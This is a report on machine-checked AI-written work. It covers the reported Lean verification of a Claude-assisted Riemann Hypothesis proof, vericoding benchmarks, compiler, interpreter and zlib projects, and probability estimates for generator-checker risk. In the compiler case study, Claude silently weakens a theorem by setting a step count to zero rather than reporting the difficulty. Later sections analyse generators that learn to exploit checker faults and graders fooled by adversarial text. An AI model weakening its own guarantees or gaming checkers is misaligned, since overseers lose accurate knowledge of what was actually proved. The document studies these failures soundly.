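$$\forall s \in \mathbb{C}:\quad \zeta(s) = 0 \;\wedge\; s \ne 1 \;\wedge\; \neg\exists n \in \mathbb{N}.\; s = -2(n+1) \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \mathrm{Re}(s) = \tfrac12.$$

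Every Lean function must return a value for every input, so Mathlib gives $\zeta(1)$ an arbitrary value. The condition $s \ne 1$ keeps the hypothesis from depending on that value.

The formula fits on one line, but it states the Riemann Hypothesis only if $\zeta$ is defined correctly. Lean gives a sum the value 0 when it doesn't converge absolutely. If $\zeta$ were defined by the sum above for every $s$, $\zeta(1/4)$ would therefore be 0, and a generator could "disprove" the hypothesis in a few lines. Mathlib instead defines the extended function and includes proofs that it equals the sum wherever the sum converges absolutely. Loeffler and Stoll used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would have been hard with a wrong definition.

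### The proof and its verification

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, began working on the Riemann Hypothesis in earnest on 6 October 2026 and had the main breakthrough on 15 November, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He used an internal version of Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* outlines the method from his four-page note. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof relies on a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced the technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

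On 20 November he released 17,374,215 lines of Lean and no readable proof. The *Hindustan Times* article expected that reviewing the stated theorem and searching for gaps and extra assumptions could take weeks. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result the next day. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints their joint statement, which follows four criteria that the Xena blog had published eight days before the release. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also kept a public log of his own checks. Together, the checks went as follows:

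1. **Compilation.** Sutherland compiled all 175,187 modules, as Lean calls its files, without an error. Dozens of other people did the same and obtained identical export files of the raw proof. This shows that the release is complete.

2. **Replay in the kernel.** unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that every module passed. Sutherland was still running the official kernel on the complete export on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). The joint statement had already listed that kernel among the successful checkers a day earlier, so presumably somebody else had finished such a run.

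3. **Axioms.** The five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

4. **Comparison of the statement.** The community wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and contains the hypothesis. Two tools, Comparator and a comparison function in con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly that statement.

5. **Other checkers.** These worked on the exported file. Sutherland's run of nanoda took 27 minutes 42 seconds, and con-leche needed 3 minutes 15 seconds. Lean4Lean passed all the modules, though five first hit a limit on computation steps and went through only after he raised it. The communities also list con-ron and several third-party checkers.

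Head Topics adds that Sutherland examined whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This is the method of proving expected consequences, applied after the proof was written. It tests the definitions in a way that neither the kernel nor the comparison does.

The official kernel and a version of nanoda both accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture four months before Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argued that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. Acceptance by the verified checkers con-leche and con-ron is therefore stronger evidence, although the communities' claim that these checkers "cannot accept a false proof" does not account for the compilers and the hardware.

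Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the verification programs have unnoticed bugs at once. It could also be wrong if Mathlib's definition of the zeta function contained an error, which no checker would catch. This is very unlikely, because specialists have vetted the definition and theorems have already been proved from it.

The evidence is slightly weaker for the generalised hypothesis, which extends the claim to a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Sutherland's comparison covered this version, but the joint statement certifies only the classical hypothesis, so readers have to rely on his log or read the formal statement themselves.

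### What mathematicians still lack

International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. He pointed out that no human fully understands it yet. That includes Alpöge, who admits in a footnote that he isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

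The Lean code doesn't explain the proof well. In Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge says that it is "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and suspects that much of it will prove unnecessary. He also says that the 250,000-page written version reported by many newspapers was a joke. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft exposition of the methods. Until someone finishes the exposition, mathematicians can cite the theorem but can't easily tell which of its ideas would help with other problems.

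Mathematicians were still working through a rival proof when Alpöge's appeared. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written the 900-page draft without AI and shared it with them months earlier. A person can read his argument, but nobody could yet vouch for it, whereas Alpöge's proof was certified before anyone could follow it.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as "Unsolved" when unwire.hk checked on 22 November. Under its rules, as MathWorld summarises them, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians worldwide must generally accept it, so the prize can't be awarded before late 2028. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, the institute calls the announcement historic but expects an "arduous" path to "rigorous human understanding". It acknowledges that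 the rules date from a time when formal verification was far less developed, but keeps their principles, which concern understanding as well as correctness. The institute isn't disputing the kernel's verdict by keeping them, since a kernel doesn't test for human understanding.

### What carries over to software

The certification took only a day because nobody needed to read the 17 million lines. The reviewers had to trust a one-line statement and the definitions behind it, all of which other people had already examined. Software has a comparable ratio of human-reviewed to machine-checked text only for single properties, such as the valve's speed limit, or for programs that do something simple in a complicated way, like a fast sorting routine.

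It also helped that Loeffler and Stoll had published their work in July 2025, without knowing of any proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have changed the statement to fit the proof. Software has similarly independent specifications wherever there is a public standard. Reservoir's *SP1 Lean* describes a project that verifies components of SP1, a system for proving that a program ran correctly on a RISC-V processor. Its specification is the official formal model of RISC-V, so nobody on the project had to decide what an instruction should do. File formats, cryptographic algorithms and programming languages could be specified once in the same way, but a company's refund rules can't, because they exist only in that company.

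Definitions in Mathlib get tested by use. If its definition of the zeta function were wrong, someone trying to prove a known theorem about the function would eventually get stuck. Software teams could get the same benefit by sharing formal definitions of memory, network protocols or machine arithmetic, and to some extent they do. The top layer of a specification, which describes what the product is for, usually has one user and gets no such testing.

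Once the kernels have accepted the Riemann Hypothesis, nothing more has to be done, but an accepted program still has to run on a real machine with real inputs. False assumptions about the machine or its inputs caused most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified systems. A proof about a product may also cover only part of it, whereas a proof of a theorem covers the whole theorem. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, explains that the Lean work on a version of SP1 established strong security properties for "certain parts" of the system.

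A bloated proof doesn't make a theorem any less true, but a program with 17 million lines of unnecessary code may be too slow, impossible to maintain and full of functions that nobody asked for, even if it meets its specification. Software teams can tolerate bloat as mathematicians do only in the proof that the program meets its specification, because that proof never runs. Even there they should expect some trouble, because the program will change and the proof will have to change with it, whereas a theorem's statement stays fixed.

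## Machine-written software accepted by verifiers, 2024 to 2026

AI models now solve most small exercises in verified programming, and in 2026 people also used them to build or verify complete programs. Benchmarks provide fairly good evidence about the exercises. Most of the evidence about the complete programs comes from the people who built them, so readers have to check what each project proved.

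### What the benchmarks ask for

Benchmark scores depend on how much of the work is left to the model. DafnyBench supplies a finished program with its specification, and the model adds only the annotations that Dafny needs for the proof, such as loop invariants. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) supplies only the specification, and the model writes both the program and the proof. VerifyThisBench starts from a description in ordinary language, so the model has to write the specification too. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes Dalek Bench, where the model must repair incomplete proofs in an existing Lean project, using the project's own definitions and lemmas, without changing the specification.

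One vericoding task is to add two binary numbers, stored as lists of digits with the least significant digit first. If both lists contain only 0s and 1s, the result must too, and its value must be the sum of their values. For [1, 1] and [1], which stand for 3 and 1, the result [0, 0, 1] is correct.

The model fills marked gaps in a fixed file, so it can't change the specification. It gets five attempts (ten on the hardest set, arithmetic with big numbers) and receives the verifier's error messages after each failure. An attempt succeeds if the verifier accepts the completed file and a script finds none of the known ways to bypass the proof, such as `assume(false)` in Dafny or `sorry` in Lean.

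### From 2025 to 2026

Bursuc and colleagues ran nine models on more than 2,000 tasks in each language:

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

Their headline figures are in the last column, but the middle column is more relevant to a team that uses one model. The models wrote code easily, and their failures were mostly in the proofs. Dafny's solver finds much of each proof by itself, and Dafny's whole numbers have no upper limit. Verus programs use Rust's fixed-size numbers, so the model must also rule out overflow. For Lean, Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models had trained mainly on mathematics and had seen few proofs about programs. On DafnyBench, which sets an easier task, the best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89%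 in 2025.

The Lean scores soon became outdated. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) selected the 423 Lean tasks with the most reliable specifications. Under the 2025 procedure and without a reasoning phase, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of them, barely more than GPT-5's 22.5%. Yao then let the model reason before answering, see its earlier attempts and search Lean's mathematics library. With ten calls per task, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% of the tasks, for about 15 cents each. With fifty calls, it solved 95.0%.

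That leaves about 21 unsolved tasks. Even if all of them were among the 62 big-number tasks, GPT-5.4 solved at least 41 of those, whereas the nine models of 2025 had solved eight between them. Most of the improvement seems to come from the way Yao ran the model, so a team that tried this in 2025 and gave up has reason to try again with both a better procedure and a newer model.

Planning the program and its proof together can improve the procedure. Li and colleagues give the example of finding the largest number in a list. A program can compare the first number with the largest of the rest, and the proof then follows the same steps. A program that carries a running maximum through the list is also correct, but its proof needs an extra lemma that holds for every starting value. If a model writes the code first, the need for this lemma may become clear only after many failed proofs. Across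 three benchmarks and four models, planning both together solved 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points more tasks than the better of two alternatives.

Scores are much lower on lemmas from ordinary C programs. In *Agentic Verification of Software Systems*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the verification tool Frama-C to turn annotated C code into lemmas for Rocq. A typical lemma states that a variable must equal 10 at a certain point, given half a dozen facts about the path the program took to get there. Their agent proved 30.9% of these lemmas, compared with 48.0% of a set from mathematics. It also proved 12 lemmas about memory-management code in the Linux kernel. The agent and the tasks differ from Yao's, so the gap between 31% and 95% doesn't measure how much harder C is, but it does show that a single benchmark score is a poor guide to results on a team's own code.

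### Trivial solutions and contamination

In Lean, a program can take a shortcut on the binary addition task by converting both lists to ordinary whole numbers, adding them and converting the sum back. Yao reproduces an attempt by Claude Opus 4.7 that does this on a closely related task. Such a program meets the specification but relies on Lean's built-in arithmetic, while the task comes from cryptography, where the point is to do the arithmetic digit by digit. In Dafny and Verus, Bursuc and colleagues partly prevent the shortcut by marking the conversion function as *ghost code*, which exists only for the proof and can't run.

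They also read a random sample of accepted solutions. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the model had correctly solved a different task from the intended one.

It is harder to tell how much models benefit from having seen the answers in training. About half of the specifications in the vericoding benchmark are new, and the rest come from existing collections. In Dafny, the nine models together solved 71.9% of the tasks taken from DafnyBench, which partly comes from public code repositories, and 77.9% of a new set based on the documentation of NumPy, a library for numerical computing. So memorised answers don't obviously explain the 2025 scores, though the new tasks could be easier, which would hide the effect. By 2026, the tasks and the earlier models' solutions had been public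 for months. GPT-5.4 may have seen them in training, but if it had simply memorised them, it should have solved more than 24.6% without reasoning.

### A compiler pass proved in Rocq

Benchmark tasks typically need fewer than 100 lines of code, so they don't show whether a model can keep a large proof consistent. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, tested this on CertiCoq, a compiler that translates Rocq programs into C or WebAssembly. The coding agent Claude Code had to prove the correctness of an existing compiler pass that names every intermediate result, turning `f (g x)` into `let y = g x in f y`.

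Human experts had taken several months to write a 5,294-line proof that a similar pass was correct. Using that proof as a template, the model wrote 7,783 lines in about 96 hours. Paraskevopoulou supervised it intermittently alongside other work and didn't log her time, so it is not known how much human effort the model saved.

It needed some help. It first tried to continue a proof that people had abandoned, and kept repeating itself without making progress until Paraskevopoulou told it to start again from the template. She also chose which case it should work on next, pointed out that its main theorem was too narrow to use inside larger programs, and corrected two proof commands by hand.

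The finished theorem for whole programs covers those that terminate:

$$source \Downarrow v \;\Longrightarrow\; \exists v'.\; target \Downarrow v' \;\wedge\; v \approx v'.$$

The theorem guarantees that if the source program finishes with the value $v$, the translated program finishes with a matching value $v'$. It doesn't cover a source program that runs forever, so a pass that turned an endless loop into a program returning 0 would satisfy it. Any two functions also count as matching, so the theorem guarantees little about a program whose result is a function.

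The usual way to handle programs that never terminate is to prove that the translated program takes at least as many steps as the source. This doesn't work here because the pass can reduce the number of steps. For example, applying one variable to another takes three steps before translation and two afterwards. The model found this counterexample itself, but it had also replaced the step count in the theorem with zero instead of reporting the difficulty. The change came to light only during work on the top-level theorem. Rocq couldn't have flagged it, because the weaker statement was true.

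### An interpreter with a verified core

Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, had the model write the specification as well. They gave it the manual's descriptions of 47 instructions for a basic RISC-V processor and asked for an interpreter, a program that carries out those instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 finished within 30 minutes, and nobody reviewed or edited anything during the run.

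Functions in Rocq can't read files or print, so the agent put the processor's logic into a verified core and the rest into a C++ shell. The core has 1,859 lines of Rocq, about half of them specifications and proofs. A tool translated the core's functions into 2,848 lines of C++, and the shell has another 88.

The proofs cover what each instruction changes and what it leaves alone. For example, the instruction `jalr` jumps to an address that it computes from a register. The agent proved that the new address is the register's value plus an offset, with the last bit set to 0; that the return address goes into the right register; and that memory and all other registers stay the same.

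These guarantees hold for the running program only if the translation into C++ is correct, which Fang and Xiong assume, and no proof covers the shell. Rocq's integers have no upper limit, but the C++ code stores them in 64 bits, so a correct translation also requires every value to stay in range.

The unreviewed specification is a greater concern, because it may contain the same mistake as the code. The interpreter passed 265 tests, but the model wrote those too. It also ran for 12 hours on 98.2 million fuzzed inputs without crashing or hanging, but that test doesn't detect wrong results, such as an incorrect sum. Comparing the interpreter's results with an established emulator, or with the official formal model of RISC-V, would be a much better check.

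Fang and Xiong gave the same task to an agent that used Dafny. It wrote 2,070 lines but didn't complete the verification within 30 minutes. When Dafny's solver timed out, the agent got no information about the cause, whereas Rocq showed exactly which part of the proof was still open. This reverses the ranking of the 2025 benchmarks, where Dafny scored highest by far. A solver may be more convenient for small tasks and less so for large ones, but one run with each tool is weak evidence.

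### A geometry library with 93 lines to trust

In a *Show HN* post on the forum Hacker News, the developer permute asks readers to trust 93 lines of specification instead of more than 1,000 lines of AI-written code. The Lean program computes the intersection of two solids whose surfaces are made of triangles. The specification determines the surface of the result exactly and requires the triangles to fit together properly.

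The AI wrote more than 60,000 lines of proof, about 60 for every line of code. For comparison, Tu and colleagues put the proofs for the CompCert compiler at 100,000 lines, eight times the length of its code. permute guided the AI through a series of milestones. In an earlier project on flat polygons, permute found that older models needed multi-step proof strategies, while Opus 4.8 produced the code and the proof in one go.

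A proof is particularly valuable here because geometry programs tend to fail in rare cases that random tests almost never produce, such as two faces that lie in exactly the same plane. The program avoids rounding errors by calculating with exact fractions, which makes it slow. A faster version could use floating-point numbers for part of the work, but then a reader would also have to trust assumptions about how those numbers behave.

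permute once saw holes in a displayed object. The verified code had computed it correctly, but an overflow occurred in the unverified code that converts the exact fractions to floating-point numbers for the graphics card. Being short doesn't make the specification readable for everyone either. One forum user expected to understand thousands of lines of sloppy code more easily than these 93.

### lean-zip and its two bugs

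lean-zip has had a more demanding test than the other projects, because somebody outside it attacked the finished program. Kim Morrison, of the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude agents rewrite the widely used compression library zlib in Lean, with minimal guidance and no special tools. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* gives the main theorem, which in ordinary notation is

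$$\forall d, \ell:\quad |d| < 2^{30} \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathit{decompress}(\mathit{compress}(d, \ell)) = d.$$

In lean-zip, compressing any data $d$ under 1 GB at any compression level $\ell$ and then decompressing it provably returns the original data. An agent chose the size limit because it made the proof easier. The theorem would also hold for two functions that return their input unchanged. Other theorems cover parts of the compression method, but part of the evidence that lean-zip behaves like zlib is that it passed zlib's test suite. In February 2026, the agents were still working on a faster version and a proof that it is equivalent to the original.

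*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the attack. Its author removed all theorems and documentation so that the attacking agent, also Claude, wouldn't stop searching because the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with tools that detect memory errors, and wrote 48 malicious files itself. After more than 105 million runs, it had found two bugs.

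One bug was in lean-zip's module for reading ZIP archives, which has no theorems. An archive records the size of its compressed contents. lean-zip requested that much memory without first comparing the number with the size of the file, a check that the ordinary `unzip` program makes. A 156-byte archive with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made lean-zip run out of memory and crash.

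The other was in Lean's run-time system, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store $n$ bytes, it reserves $24 + n$, and it calculates the sum in 64-bit arithmetic. If an archive claims the largest possible size, the sum wraps around:

$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}.$$

The program then reserves 23 bytes and may write far more than that, which can corrupt other data. This is the same kind of error as in the faulty valve function. The Lean bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, and a fix was pending when the post appeared. An attacker could reach the bug through the archive reader, so the missing size comparison exposed lean-zip to both problems.

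The agent found no memory errors in the compiled Lean code itself. That is impressive for a program of this kind, but it is probably due more to Lean's type system than to the theorems, since Lean code without theorems is also largely memory-safe. The fuzzers looked for crashes and memory errors, so they hardly tested whether decompression returns the right data.

The author compares the result with the 2011 study of Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Xuejun Yang and colleagues compiled each program with several compilers and compared what the compiled versions did. They found faults in CompCert's front end, which nobody had proved correct at the time, but none in its verified optimisation passes. Their method is the better test of a correctness proof because it detects wrong results as well as crashes. Both studies support the conclusion that Fonseca and colleagues reached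 about distributed systems, that testers should start with the parts that have no proof.

### Listing and testing the unproved parts

A team can turn this into a routine by listing every part of the program, what the theorems establish about it, and a test aimed at what they leave out. For lean-zip, the list might begin like this:

| Part | What the main theorem covers | Useful test |
|---|---|---|
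| Compression and decompression under 1 GB | A round trip returns the original data | Exchange files with other programs that use the format |
| The same functions from 1 GB upwards | Nothing | Round trips with very large files |
| ZIP archive reader | Nothing | Archives with false sizes, damaged headers or missing ends |
| Lean's run-time system | Nothing | Extreme sizes, with tools that detect memory errors |
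| Lean's compiler | Nothing | Compare results with zlib on the same compressed files |

The list should include every conversion between the verified code and the outside world, because permute's overflow occurred in one. The team can also shorten the list by proving more. A theorem that the archive reader never requests more bytes than the file contains would have ruled out both routes into lean-zip, although the bug in the run-time system would have remained for other programs.

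### Use in industry

The best-documented industrial cases show that companies deploy verified code, but they aren't evidence about AI-written programs. Amazon uses the Cedar language described earlier. According to slides from Lean (2026), it also uses SampCert, which generates random noise to protect individuals' privacy in one of its data-sharing services. SampCert has more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof, generates one type of noise over twice as fast as a common alternative, and has a peer-reviewed paper from 2025. A custom tool translates it for deployment, so users have to trust that tool instead of Lean's compiler. Microsoft is verifying a Rust version of its cryptographic library SymCrypt. Its engineers write ordinary Rust, which Aeneas translates into Lean, and the code keeps changing during verification.

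Claims about AI-written software are mostly about the future. In *The New York Times*, Metz reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the start-ups &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence hope to verify the world's software with Lean. &Truth and others want to do in hours or days what takes experts years. Metz gives no results from products.

*When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* predicts that verified code generation could cut certification time in aerospace, cars and medical devices from years to weeks. That is very optimistic, because a proof does not replace tests on the hardware or qualification of the tools.

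None of the four projects would be ready for a safety-critical product. lean-zip and the geometry library depend on Lean's run-time system, and an aircraft project would have to verify any part of it that runs on the aircraft. The theorems about them don't limit running time or memory use, and exact fractions can grow very long during a calculation. No human has reviewed the interpreter's specification. The compiler proof doesn't cover programs that run forever, and most control software is meant to run forever.

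A small function like the valve controller would be a more realistic start. A model could write it in C or SPARK without memory allocation, and the project could measure its running time on the actual processor.

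## Estimating the risk that remains

After a checker accepts an AI-written valve function, the team still has to decide whether the remaining risk is small enough. Rough arithmetic helps, mainly by showing which part of the risk is worth reducing. Nobody has measured the probabilities involved for a real generator and checker, so the figures below are illustrative unless a named source gives them.

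### From error rate to risk

Suppose 20% of the generator's candidates violate the specification. The checker accepts 1 in 1,000 of those and 70% of the rest. For 10,000 candidates, that gives:

| Candidates that | Number | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| violate the specification | 2,000 | 2 |
| meet the specification | 8,000 | 5,600 |

So 2 of the 5,602 accepted outputs violate the specification, or about 1 in 2,800. Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If $v$ is the share of candidates that violate the specification, $\varepsilon$ the false-acceptance rate and $a$ the share of correct candidates that the checker accepts, then

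$$P(\text{violates} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{v\,\varepsilon}{v\,\varepsilon + (1-v)\,a}.$$

Changing one number at a time has these effects:

| Change (illustrative) | Accepted outputs that violate the specification |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 2,800 |
| 80% of candidates violate it | 1 in 176 |
| 99% of candidates violate it | 1 in 8 |
| The checker accepts only 7% of correct candidates | 1 in 281 |
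| The checker accepts 1 in 10,000 faulty candidates | 1 in 28,000 |

If the checker is sound, $\varepsilon$ is 0 and the generator's quality doesn't affect the remaining risk. Otherwise, the risk depends heavily on both the generator's quality and false rejections, which raise the faulty share of accepted outputs by removing correct ones.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same formula for a verifier that accepts every correct answer, and proves that the risk rises as the generator gets weaker. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found this effect in practice in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They took AI-written programs that had passed the ordinary tests of two coding benchmarks and ran much more thorough tests on them. Weaker models had a larger share of their accepted programs fail.

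### Adding doubt about the specification

Now add a 2% chance that the specification is wrong in a way that matters, and assume that an accepted output then fails its users. The total risk is

$$0.02 + 0.98 \times \tfrac{1}{2800} \approx 2.04\%.$$

A checker ten times better reduces this to 2.00%. Halving the doubt about the specification reduces it to 1.04%.

Unlike the checker's error rate, the 2% applies to all the outputs at once. If the team checks 1,000 outputs against the same specification, it should expect the checker to let through about 0.4 faulty ones, but there is also a 2% chance that all 1,000 are wrong.

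Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, draws on experience to rank the dangers of formal verification in a similar order, with wrong formalisation first, gaps in what the proof covers second, and an unsound tool "a distant third". He thinks assessors could justify probabilities of about $10^{-4}$ for each of the first two and $10^{-5}$ or less for the tool. He has in mind small safety monitors whose specifications people have challenged in many ways. For an ordinary specification, even 2% may be optimistic, since half of the human-written specifications in the CLEVER benchmark contained arguable errors.

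### Repeated attempts

Suppose a generator can't solve a task at all and submits 50 faulty candidates. If each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{50} \approx 4.9\%.$$

After 693 attempts, the chance reaches 50%. Any output accepted on such a task is faulty, since the generator has nothing else to offer.

Retries therefore concentrate false acceptances on the hardest tasks. If 100 of a team's 10,000 tasks are beyond the generator, one attempt at each of the 100 produces 0.1 false acceptances on average, and 50 attempts at each produce about five. A reviewer who sees only the accepted code can't tell which five were wrongly accepted, but one who also has a log of attempts per task can start with the tasks that took the most.

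Stroebl and colleagues worked out when to stop generating new attempts. They gave a correct accepted program a value of 1 and tried different penalties for a faulty one. Even with no penalty for extra attempts, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For a weak model, it could be zero if the penalty for a faulty program exceeded the value of a correct one. They used ordinary tests as the checker and assumed that proof checkers have no false acceptances. The kernel bugs of 2026 show that this assumption is only approximately true.

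### Why the attempts aren't independent

A deterministic checker gives the same verdict every time it runs on the same candidate. A fault in the checker therefore lets through a fixed set of faulty candidates. The error rate is the share of faulty candidates in ordinary use that fall into this set, rather than a random chance of error on each submission.

The calculation above overestimates the risk if the generator submits the same faulty program 50 times. The checker accepts all 50 copies or none, so the chance of a false acceptance stays at 1 in 1,000.

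The estimate is far too optimistic if the generator learns from the checker's verdicts. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of its candidates exploits the fault, and training rewards acceptance on tasks the generator can't solve correctly. If each round of training doubles that share, the checker's false-acceptance rate rises from 0.1% to over 50% after nine rounds, even though the checker hasn't changed.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers used in training, reports that AI models that grade answers accept far more wrong answers when somebody searches for text that fools them than they do on ordinary test sets. A proof kernel is much harder to fool, but its error rate on proofs that weren't written to fool it is an equally poor guide to what such a search would find.

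A team can reduce the problem by training the generator with one checker and releasing code only after a second checker with different faults accepts it.

### A checker that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, ask how likely the simple component is to have any fault at all, rather than how often it fails.

Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. The backup is hard-wired and so much simpler that it might have none.

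Call the complex system A and the simple one B. A *demand* is an event that requires a shutdown. Let $p_A$ be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and $p_B$ the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that at least one demand exists on which it would fail. The derivation takes three steps:

1. If A works on this demand, the reactor shuts down. If B is perfect, it also shuts down. So both systems can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
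2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does.
3. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about B and doesn't affect whether A fails on this demand. The probability of both is therefore the product of the two.

$$P(\text{both fail}) \;\le\; P(A \text{ fails and } B \text{ is imperfect}) \;=\; p_A \times p_B$$

This multiplication isn't valid for the failure rates of two ordinary programs, because some demands are difficult for both. When one program fails, the demand is probably difficult, so the other is more likely to fail too. The third step avoids this problem because perfection doesn't vary from one demand to the next.

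*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains the assumption with two urns. One contains every demand that could arise, and the other contains every program that B's developers might have written. Someone draws a ball from each urn, and neither draw affects the other.

The result also assumes that $p_A$ and $p_B$ are known. In practice an assessor has only beliefs about them, and the beliefs may be linked. Failures of A in testing could suggest that the engineers misunderstood the requirements, which would cast doubt on B too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability $C$ for causes common to both systems and assume that the whole system fails in that case:

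$$P(\text{both fail}) \;\le\; C + (1 - C)\, p_A\, p_B$$

With their example values of $C = 10^{-5}$, $p_A = 10^{-3}$ and $p_B = 10^{-2}$, the bound is about $2 \times 10^{-5}$, and half of it comes from $C$.

An assessor who can't say how the beliefs are linked gets a much weaker bound. *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2012) considers someone who is 95% sure that $p_A$ is below $10^{-5}$ and 95% sure that $p_B$ is below $10^{-2}$. The product of the two limits is $10^{-7}$, but the bound on the expected failure probability is about 5%, because both beliefs might be wrong at once.

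### Does this apply to a generator and a checker?

Littlewood and Rushby extend their result to a simple monitor watching a complex system, which is closer to a checker and a generator. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, favour such guards for AI because they consider near-complete understanding of an AI component infeasible. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) excludes AI from the guards themselves because it could make their behaviour unverifiable.

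In this use of the formula, A's failure becomes a faulty candidate, and B's imperfection becomes a fault in the checker that could cause a false acceptance. If 20% of candidates are faulty and the checker has a 1% chance of such a fault, the probability that a candidate is both faulty and accepted is at most 0.2%. About 56% of candidates pass, so the probability that an accepted candidate is faulty is at most about 0.36%.

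This calculation works for a generator that has never had contact with the checker, but not for one trained on the checker's verdicts, because the chance that its code is faulty then depends on whether the checker is faulty. If the checker has a fault, the generator may learn to exploit it and stop writing correct code. In the worst case, every candidate is faulty whenever the checker is, and the bound rises from 0.2% to 1%, the probability that the checker is faulty.

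That weaker bound is still useful because it holds for any number of attempts: a perfect checker never accepts a faulty output, whatever the generator has learned. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues point out that a program's probability of being perfect is a lower limit on its probability of running without failure for any period, however long.

| Faulty candidates submitted (illustrative) | Checker with an independent 1 in 1,000 error rate | Checker with a 1% chance of being imperfect |
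|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | at most 1% |
| 50 | 4.9% | at most 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | at most 1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | at most 1% |

A soundness proof is therefore more useful against a persistent generator than a low measured error rate. Zhao and colleagues also consider "quasi-perfect" systems, which fail so rarely that nobody should expect a failure in their lifetime. A failure probability of $10^{-4}$ per demand is low enough for a reactor with about 100 demands in 50 years, but not for a checker, because the generator can submit a million candidates to find the rare one that passes.

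A surprising acceptance deserves suspicion even if the checker has only a 1% chance of being faulty. Suppose people give a model a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a famous problem and assume that it would find and exploit any fault in the checker. If the checker then accepts a solution, a fault is about ten times as likely as a real solution. Kumar's disproof of the Collatz conjecture was a case of this kind. The obvious response is to run other checkers on the same solution.

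The specification fits into the formula less well. Littlewood and Rushby define a perfect system as one that never has a critical failure, and explain that a valid correctness proof isn't enough because the specification may be flawed. A checker with a soundness theorem can thus still be imperfect in their sense. If the generator and the checker both work from the same misread requirement, the error is a common cause and belongs in $C$. With $C$ at 2%, the first bound becomes

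$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.2 \times 0.01 \approx 2.2\%.$$

False alarms are less dangerous before release than in operation. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated the real, very fast roll of a stalling aircraft as faulty data and triggered a reset that blanked the cockpit displays while the pilots were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor had worked as specified. When a checker wrongly rejects a new valve function before release, the old one usually stays in service. But a false acceptance lasts longer than a missed alarm, because the faulty program runs until somebody replaces it.

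### A template for the assurance claim

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines an assurance claim as a statement that the people concerned must be sufficiently confident in. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want each claim to be justified by an argument based on evidence, preferably in deductive steps. For an accepted output, the claim should identify exactly what the checker accepted and list everything else that must be true.

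The valve entries below are invented. They assume that a small program has run the compiled function on every valid pair of inputs, on the same type of processor as the controller's.

| Part of the claim | Valve controller | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The compiled function, identified by a cryptographic hash | The controller's copy has the same hash |
| Specification, version 2 | The output is the position nearest the request, within 0 to 100 and within 5 of `prev` | Proof that each input pair permits exactly one output |
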